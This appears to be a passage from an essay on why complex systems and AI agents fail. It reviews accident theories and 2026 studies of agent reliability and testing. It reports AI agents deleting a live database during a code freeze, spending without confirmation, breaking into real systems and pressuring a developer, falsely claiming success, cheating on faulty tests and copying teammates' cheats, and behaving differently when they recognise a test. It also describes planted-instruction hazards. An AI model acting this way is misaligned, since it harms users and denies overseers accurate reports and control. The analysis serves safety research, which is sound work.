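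More safeguards don't necessarily help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, mention two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that contradicted each other and left the operators more confused. Reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem either. On their reading of Perrow, giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling between parts but makes the system harder to follow, while central control makes it easier to follow but tightens the coupling.

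Perrow distinguished normal accidents from component failures, which he recognized are far more common. The 2010 flash crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, is a good candidate for a normal accident.

A group of researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ought to have had frequent disasters and did not. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and the power grid, and called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits that they have in common:

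- They study near misses, and take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They keep people with different expertise who will question the obvious explanation.
- A small group always knows the current state of the operation in detail.
- Teams practise improvising when something unexpected happens.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and stop work, whatever their rank.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work like this. His example is face recognition, which led police to 234 wanted people at 15 public events in South Wales but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Staff with time to check each alarm might manage that error rate, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not.

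The two schools disagree less than they appear to, because an accident can be inevitable without being likely any time soon. If four independent safeguards each fail on one occasion in 100, all four fail together on one occasion in 100 million. With 1,000 dangerous occasions a year, that means one accident every 100,000 years, which is too rare for engineers to worry about. But if a single cause defeats all four safeguards on one occasion in 100,000, there is about one accident a century. The MAX had a shared cause of this kind. The bad sensor triggered MCAS and also set off false warnings about speed and altitude, which distracted the pilots, the last safeguard.

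High reliability can also decline over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how staff with a good record gradually depart from written procedures to save effort. This causes no problems for years, until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together and they no longer can.

### Testing the explanations

Perrow's theory fits only part of what happened in these four cases. The Therac-25's software had the hidden interactions he described, and an overdose took about a second, but the accidents went on for 19 months, long enough to withdraw the machine. The MAX was tightly coupled once in the air, but the cause was a simple chain from one sensor to one control surface, and an engineer had asked about it three years before. Robodebt was neither complex nor tightly coupled, since its central error was a division anyone could check by hand and the debts took weeks to arrive.

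The habits of high-reliability organisations would have helped with both the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX. AECL told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no earlier overdoses, although hospitals had already reported several. The Lion Air captain's log entry left out information the next crew needed. These habits seem less likely to have stopped Robodebt. People on an aircraft carrier agree about what counts as a disaster and would be among its victims. The officials who ran Robodebt wanted to recover money, and a more reliable organisation with the same aim might have recovered even more, while the harm fell on people outside the department.

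Air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's examples, may not show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. Leveson and three colleagues argued in 2009 that it is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling, for example by keeping aircraft well apart.

Leveson's theory treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Each level controls the one below it by giving instructions and receiving feedback, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate. In her method, analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then look for conditions in which it would be dangerous to give an instruction, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or not long enough. These conditions can arise even when no part has broken.

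| Case | Dangerous instruction | Feedback that was missing or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Fire the strong beam with no target in place | An independent check of the turntable |
| 737 MAX | Push the nose down in normal flight | The second sensor |
| Robodebt | Demand repayment without evidence of a debt | Legal advice and tribunal rulings |
| Health-care algorithm | No extra care for patients who needed it | Patients' actual health |

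Leveson's theory fits all four cases, which is an advantage over the other two theories, but it is hard to refute because almost any harm looks like inadequate control once it has happened. The theory is useful if it leads analysts to find hazards in advance, and that depends on which losses they list at the start. If Robodebt's managers had listed only "benefits paid in error", the scheme might have passed the analysis. Kroll and colleagues, who favour Leveson's approach, similarly warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed the analysis.

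### Foreseeable and ignored

Kroll and colleagues think the debate about inevitability starts from the common but mistaken view that disasters are freak events nobody could have predicted. On closer inspection, the hazards "were well-known beforehand but not acted upon". Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. At Silicon Valley Bank, a test by the risk staff showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. They changed the model's assumptions, and about two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

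The paper attributes the harm to incentives, constant haste, cultures that punish people for reporting bad news, and the practice of leaving operators to deal with design problems. If this is right, it counts against Perrow, since an accident that somebody predicted and could have prevented was not inevitable. It also counts against technical fixes, or at least those that work by producing more warnings. Boeing already had a warning about the single sensor, and another test with the same result would have gone to the same managers under the same schedule.

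There is too little evidence to conclude that disasters usually happen this way. Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters to illustrate their points and did not count how often the hazard was known beforehand. Hindsight is also a problem. Suppose the engineers on a large project raise 500 concerns, and one of them turns out to predict a fatal accident. Investigators will find the email that raised it, but before the accident the managers had 500 concerns to weigh. To judge the managers fairly, we would need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms.

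This defence is somewhat convincing for the Therac-25, where the warnings did not identify the fault, and more convincing for the health-care algorithm, whose developers apparently had no warning. It is weak for Boeing, which recorded six times in its own documents between 2015 and 2018 that a slow response could be catastrophic, and for a government that had legal advice on the method it used.

The paper is also not quite consistent on this point. Elsewhere it follows Perrow in suggesting that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. That is a more charitable view of designers than the rest of the paper supports.

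Organisations can arrange to act on what they know. Kroll and colleagues describe how some technology companies use an "error budget", which sets in advance how much a service may fail. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again, and a manager who wants to overrule them has to do so openly. It helps that outages cost the company money. Where a product harms only outsiders, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to put pressure on the company.

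### What better engineering could have done

An engineer could fairly reply that explanations based on culture overlook some straightforward technical remedies. Hardware interlocks like the Therac-20's would probably have prevented the overdoses at Tyler, whatever AECL's managers believed about their software. The tanker's version of MCAS would very likely have saved both airliners. Changing what the health-care algorithm predicted removed most of its measured bias, without any change in the culture of American hospitals. Unlike a reporting procedure, a physical safeguard also keeps working when managers stop listening.

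The reply is right about these hazards, and it shows that engineers can sometimes eliminate a specific hazard. Leveson's method ranks such a redesign above any added control, because it removes the danger without adding another part that could fail. But none of these remedies made the existing component better at its task. AECL needed a second, independent safeguard, Boeing needed to use a sensor already on the aircraft, and the makers of the health-care algorithm needed to predict something else. In each case somebody had to recognise that the requirement was wrong, and at Boeing somebody also had to be willing to pay for the change. Robodebt is the hardest case for engineers, because the remedy was to obey the law, and the officials responsible had already been told what the law required.

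Safeguards can also disappear as technology advances. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reports that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups. She adds that some engineers trust software so much that they see little need for a separate safeguard.

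## Do more capable AI models misbehave less often?

Researchers can test more directly with AI agents whether better components bring fewer unwanted effects. Companies release more capable models every few months, so researchers can give an old model and a new one the same task, tools and rules, then count what each does wrong. In such tests, newer models break explicit rules less often. They have improved much less at producing the same result when they repeat a task, and their worst mistakes can do more damage because people now let them do more.

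### Five tries at every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and reads files. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

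They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success survives when someone rewords the request, rearranges the data or makes some of the tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that reports 90% confidence and then fails gets a penalty of 0.81, the square of the gap, against 0.01 if it succeeds.
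- Safety is how often the agent breaks the rules of the job, and how bad the violations are.

Each agent tried each task five times. Let *p* be the share of those runs that succeed on one task. The variance of the results, *p*(1 − *p*), reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's outcome consistency, 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². An agent's score is its average outcome consistency over all tasks.

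Suppose two agents each try five tasks five times, and each succeeds in 15 of its 25 runs. One completes the same three tasks every time and always fails the other two, so its success rate on each task, *p*, is either 1 or 0, and its consistency score is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so *p* is 0.6 and its consistency score is 0.2², or 0.04. An ordinary benchmark would give both agents 60%. A company could give the consistent agent three of the tasks and have people do the other two, but it would have to check the inconsistent agent's results on every task.

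Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) found similar inconsistency in records of 22 somewhat older models that had each tried 108 tasks three times. In 12.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded all three times, and in 22.5% it succeeded only once or twice. So in nearly two-thirds of the pairs where the model succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once.

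The consistency formula probably makes progress look slower than it was, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent and scores 1. If an old model fails a task in all five attempts and a new one succeeds in three of five, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, though most users would call the change an improvement.

Recent models broke the rules of the airline job markedly less often, and each company's most capable model broke them least often. Wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, also improved noticeably.

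Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages would not hide a rare catastrophe. That was sensible, but it means the "small improvements" in their summary exclude one of the dimensions that improved most. The safety results are the best place to start in judging whether newer models misbehave less often, and in those results they do. This evidence is limited because an AI model judged the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal something that happens once in a thousand conversations.

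Better calibration also doesn't necessarily help a supervisor decide which answers to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for its wrong answers as for its right ones. On the GAIA benchmark, the newest models were no better than older ones at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes, and some were worse.

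### Other people's messages

A benchmark usually contains only what the task needs, whereas a real inbox is full of other people's requests. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from a simulated world of nine apps and made several versions of each. One version was clean, and the others contained up to four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task.
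- Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task does not involve.
- A tool returns an error without making clear whether the action took effect.

In one task, the user has chosen a new password for a payment app. A friend emails to say that it is too short and suggests another. The agent should use the one the user chose, because the friend has no authority over the account.

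Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present. The table groups the models by their results in the clean version.

| Models | Clean | With hazards | Points lost | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 92.9% | 46.3% | 47 | 50% |
| Middle six | 71.3% | 28.7% | 43 | 60% |
| Bottom five | 44.0% | 19.5% | 24 | 56% |

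Lia and Dipta's study doesn't show that capability makes agents more vulnerable to hazards. They conclude that the strongest models' pass rates fall the most when hazards are present. This is true in percentage points, but a model that passes 44% of its tasks without hazards cannot lose 47 points. Relative to their pass rates without hazards, the top five models lost slightly less than the others, and with hazards present they still passed more than twice as many tasks as the bottom five.

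It does show that a good score without hazards is a poor guide to which agent will cope with them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth in the clean version, with 90.8%, and first with hazards, with 72.5%. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher in the clean version but only 29.5% with hazards. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4% to 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra tried each task only once, but over 618 tasks, luck cannot explain the 43-point gap between the two OpenAI models, so the newer one improved at something the clean tasks do not measure.

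The type of hazard that caused the most failures also changed with capability. Weaker models failed most often on ambiguous errors, where the right response is to check whether the payment or message went through before sending it again. Stronger models handled those better and failed most often on requests from people with no authority over the task, which made the strongest group fail 55% of the tasks it had previously passed. This is partly because stronger agents read more, and an agent can't follow a request in an email it never opens. Averaged over all 16 models, agents that did see such a request obeyed it in 46% of runs. Greater capability prevented many mistakes, but it also meant that agents more often had to decide whose requests to follow.

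A user who read only the agents' final messages would often have believed that nothing had gone wrong. In the clean version, 27% of runs ended with an agent claiming success on an unfinished task or claiming an action it had not taken. With all the hazards present, 61% of runs ended this way.

The researchers wrote the hazards themselves and put them in every task, so these figures do not predict how often agents fail in everyday use. Small design choices also affected the results a good deal. Agents lost 3.6% of their passes when planted instructions arrived in an email and 24.3% when they arrived in a text message.

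### What the agent has to work with

An agent's behaviour also depends on its context, which here means the instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and safeguards that people give it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared three models from Meta's Llama family, each with poor and with well-prepared context, over 10,000 turns of conversation about health care and finance. The table shows the share of turns with a defect, such as an invented fact or a misused tool.

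| Model | Poor context | Good context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Llama 3, 8B) | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Mid (Llama 3.3, 70B) | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Strong (Llama 4 Maverick) | 49.0% | 0.8% |

Good context cut the overall defect rate from 65.7% to 17.8%, while moving from the mid model to the strong one only cut it from 25.2% to 24.9%. Bousetouane takes this as evidence that capability alone does not make an agent ready for use. But moving from the weak model to the mid one cut the rate from 75.3% to 25.2%, a slightly larger drop than good context produced. The "strong" model also may not have been much stronger than the mid one, and all three models are well behind those that companies sell now.

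The results call for further caution because Bousetouane works for the company that makes the testing software, a small AI model did most of the scoring, and the questions were designed to provoke failures. The poor context was also deliberately bad, so few businesses would gain this much by tidying up their instructions.

Even so, the drop from about 49% to under 1% is probably too large for these problems to explain. The rate likely fell because many of the traps depended on a fact or rule that the poor context left out. Even a very capable agent can't follow a company policy that nobody has told it about. As with the health-care algorithm that predicted costs, the remedy was to change what people asked the system to do and what information they gave it.

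### Incidents without a denominator

Agents have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. Rabanser and colleagues recount two cases from 2025. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database, although it had been instructed not to. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised. In the other case, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation.

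More serious cases came to light in 2026. All occurred during tests of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressured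 a real software developer to approve harmful code.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate per task falls, so a growing list of such stories would not show that agents are getting worse. The count also rises when more victims come forward or more journalists take an interest. Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. AI companies generally don't publish how many tasks their agents attempt, and public databases of AI incidents don't record uses in which nothing went wrong.

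Anthropic's search for further break-ins is a rare case in which the total number of transcripts is known. Its staff scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. The rate of nine in 43, also for models from Anthropic, is about one in five, which is 25 million times higher.

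The rates differ mostly because their denominators count different things. The 481 million transcripts include a great many in which the model had no way to reach a real system, while in the AISI test it had one every time. A useful rate therefore has to count opportunities to do the harm in question, and enough of them to give a precise estimate. If the 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

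A more capable model can be more careful with each action and still have more chances to do serious damage, because people give it more access. A chatbot that can only write text cannot delete a database, but people connect an agent to their databases once it seems good enough to be useful there.

### Slips and deliberate rule-breaking

A more competent agent should make fewer slips, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. It is less clear that competence reduces deliberate rule-breaking, in which an agent could follow a rule in its instructions but breaks it to get a better result. "Deliberate" here describes the agent's behavior and does not imply that it is conscious. An agent that is better at finding ways to finish a task may also be better at finding forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the hacking incidents to poor operational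 security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could behave honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the bad test. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments included about 20,000 agents.

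Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats, cheating fell but did not stop, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

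Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

The models did not change during this, so a low rate of cheating by an agent working alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar episode at Google DeepMind that nobody had planted. One of 100 agents working on a shared set of open problems found a flaw in the scoring system. Others adopted the trick under competitive pressure, and some agents objected. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safe behaviour by single agents often does not carry over to groups.

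The effect has limits. Vaid used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in 14 of the 17 experiments. Fresh agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes cheated only slightly more often if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat (39%) than if it had not (32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

Of Vaid's results, the comparison between models is the most relevant to the effect of capability. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it held one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. The two models scored within about two points of each other on Lia and Dipta's clean tasks, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the gap between them. With GPT-4.1, a much older model, the share rose from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat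 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

Differences in training probably explain more of this pattern than capability does, though the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic may have corrected this between the two versions, or the two experiments may have differed in an important way.

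### Safe because they are limited

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their makers do not want. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the models' training and the safeguards around them, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

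Better equipment made flying safer, but if METR's reviewers are right, further progress in AI will weaken the main reason for thinking that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is their limited ability. Safeguards and training would then have to provide that reassurance instead. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

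Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their judgement concerns catastrophes, so everyday misbehaviour could still be becoming rarer, since a model can make fewer mistakes each year while becoming capable of more serious harm.

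### Can developers train for reliability?

Optimists can reply that reliability has lagged because developers competed for years on average success rates, which did rise. Calibration and rule-following also improved, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect they did so because developers had begun to train for them, although companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm this. Few benchmarks have rewarded consistency, so its slow progress may be weak evidence that it is hard to achieve. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that large improvements are possible on problems that other models of similar ability fail to overcome.

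Engineers can also make agents more reliable without improving the model. Lee noticed that when a model succeeded at a task on some runs and failed on others, the failed runs had usually drifted from the tools used in the successful runs. Most of the drift came late, and one unusual step made another more likely. Lee estimates that if software checked each run three-quarters of the way through and restarted the third that had drifted furthest, the success rate among the restarted runs would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting works best where the agent's actions take effect only at the end, because it cannot undo an email or a payment.

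Some optimists argue that reliability needs no separate attention, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but think it has little practical use while models are far from perfect and people keep giving them harder tasks. The argument also depends on what counts as success. Replit's assistant could have finished its coding work and still deleted the database, and it would have passed a test that covered only the code. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user does not share.

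None of these studies fully makes the measurement needed to decide between the optimists and their critics. Researchers would have to test each new generation of models many times on the same sample of real tasks, with the same tools and permissions. They would count unauthorised or harmful actions per opportunity and report severe ones separately. The tasks would have to include some kinds of hazard that the developers had never seen. If the rate of misbehaviour fell about as fast on unfamiliar hazards as on familiar ones, that would be good evidence that training makes agents reliable in general. If it fell only on familiar hazards, developers would be correcting known faults one at a time, and new faults would still have to be discovered.

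The models would also have to behave during tests as they do in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific report on AI safety, write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the hacking incident, but that the two organizations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test.

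Comparing models on rare failures would require a very large study. Researchers would need roughly half a million runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000. The companies that run the models could collect that many from ordinary use, but few outside researchers could afford them.

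## Can unintended behaviour be found or ruled out before release?

Companies would rather find a system's rare failures before their customers do, and for aircraft and medical machines they must. Engineers can run the system many times and count the failures, or prove mathematically that a particular failure cannot happen.

### How many tests are enough?

A system whose chance of failure per use is *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing. To show that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* or worse would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without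 a failure.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, but the figure describes the test, not the probability that the system is safe. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still has a one in 20 chance of passing a test of 3,000 trials. In a test of only 1,000 trials, it has a 37% chance of a clean record, which would make it look the same as a system that never fails. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes this point about cars. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4.7/*p* trials in total to reach the same confidence.

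In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long flight controls and similar software would have to be tested to show that they were reliable enough. A common target for such software is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, using American rates of death and injury on the road. The table assumes 100 copies of the flight software, or 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

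| Claim | Testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles without an injury | 65 days |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles without a death | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths | 400 years |
| Less than one software failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours without a failure | 3,400 years |

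Testing can show whether a car injures people more often than human drivers do, but it can hardly show whether the car kills them more often. Waymo took until 2026 to cover about 270 million driverless miles, and it was carrying passengers for many of them. Better engineering makes safety harder to prove, because a car that is ten times as safe must drive ten times as far to demonstrate it.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing by much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another from a program. After the first repair the program failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth on less than 0.1%. Each bug caused failures less often than the one before, so it took longer to appear. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At ten inputs a second,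 the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Combining two separately written programs would shorten testing if they failed independently. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each one would take just 300,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that testers can't assume independence, since experiments suggested that separately written programs often share weaknesses. Measuring how often two programs fail together takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

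The British statistician Bev Littlewood similarly calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

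Extremely reliable systems do exist. The newest generation of jets has about one fatal accident in 25 million flights, but no test programme could have shown that before these jets carried passengers. Manufacturers and regulators relied instead on design rules, analysis of components and experience with earlier aircraft. They were right about most of these aircraft, but wrong about the 737 MAX, which is from the previous generation.

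### When the tests no longer match the system

The 3/*p* rule assumes that every trial samples the same system, which is no longer true after an update. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that changing a car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles it has already driven. If a fleet drives 10 million miles between updates without a death, no single version accumulates more than 10 million miles of evidence, however many years this continues. That supports a claim of fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 28 times the human rate.

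If engineers change only the colour of a menu, the miles driven before the change are still good evidence about the brakes, so "invalidates" is a little strong. But the statistics don't show how much evidence carries over, so somebody has to argue that the change could not have affected the behaviour in question. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes trace which parts depend on the altered lines. Retraining a neural network, however, adjusts numbers throughout it, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can alter another. An update seems to have introduced the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

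The rule also requires trials that match the conditions of actual use. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3 million trips in dry weather without an accident, so its testers claim less than one accident per million trips. Customers then use it all year. One trip in 1,000 meets a flooded street, and one in 100 of those trips ends in an accident. Floods alone therefore cause ten accidents per million trips, ten times the claimed limit, and more trips in dry weather would not have revealed this.

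This is distribution shift, and it can happen even if the system was tested well, because the world keeps changing after testing ends. Attackers make the problem worse because once they find an input that triggers unintended behaviour, they can use it repeatedly, even if it would occur only once in a trillion ordinary uses.

### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike brakes and autopilots, an AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, and may then behave differently in the two, even when the tasks are otherwise the same. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness.

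Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. These figures are probably close to an upper limit for these models, because the researchers asked them directly, which doesn't happen when a model is at work. The most capable models now on sale are newer than any of the 12.

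Reading a model's output for remarks about being tested is not enough to detect whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that simple measurements of the internal activity of six open models could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measurements were almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. Anthropic likewise reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

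Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily 25 models complied with requests in the two settings and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. Newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a programming task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

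The author calls this a tentative result from a couple of days' work, and it concerns only one task. But it suggests a reason to distrust Fable 5.2's good results elsewhere. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the author's other tasks with planted temptations. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated roughly three times as often on the tasks with planted temptations, yet the two models exploited weak grading about equally often. If Fable 5.2 had simply become more honest, we would expect it to improve on both kinds of task.

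A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly, so some of the apparent misbehaviour may have come from models trying to satisfy a test they had misunderstood.

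Capability tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. It may be more dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test, because a model that behaves recklessly in simulations is safe only while it can tell them from the real world. In the hacking incidents of 2026, Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions had described a simulation.

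Developers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the test results, because the error can go either way and varies between models. But they can measure it with little effort, using peralice's method of adding one line to the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a similar line to study how far models' own values bias their answers, and the line greatly reduced the bias. As the paper points out, this suggests that the models had not already been treating the unlabelled questions as a test, which makes the original measurements more believable.

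Developers don't always publish such comparisons. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice Claude Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to trust the rest of the audit.

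### Getting by with fewer tests

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more trials, and cheap computing has made it far more powerful than in 1993. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of a life-critical system. A million simulated copies running at once would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Running tests faster than real time also helps. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from over a million years to about 16 months.

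They also noted that somebody must check whether each test's output is correct, which can take longer than running the test. A bigger difficulty is that a simulator contains only what its builders put in. If they didn't think of a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a whole city, a billion simulated hours will not include one. Simulation is excellent for measuring how often a known hazard causes trouble and for practising situations too dangerous to stage, but it gives little protection against hazards that nobody has imagined. AI agents may also recognise an artificial setting as a test more easily than a real one.

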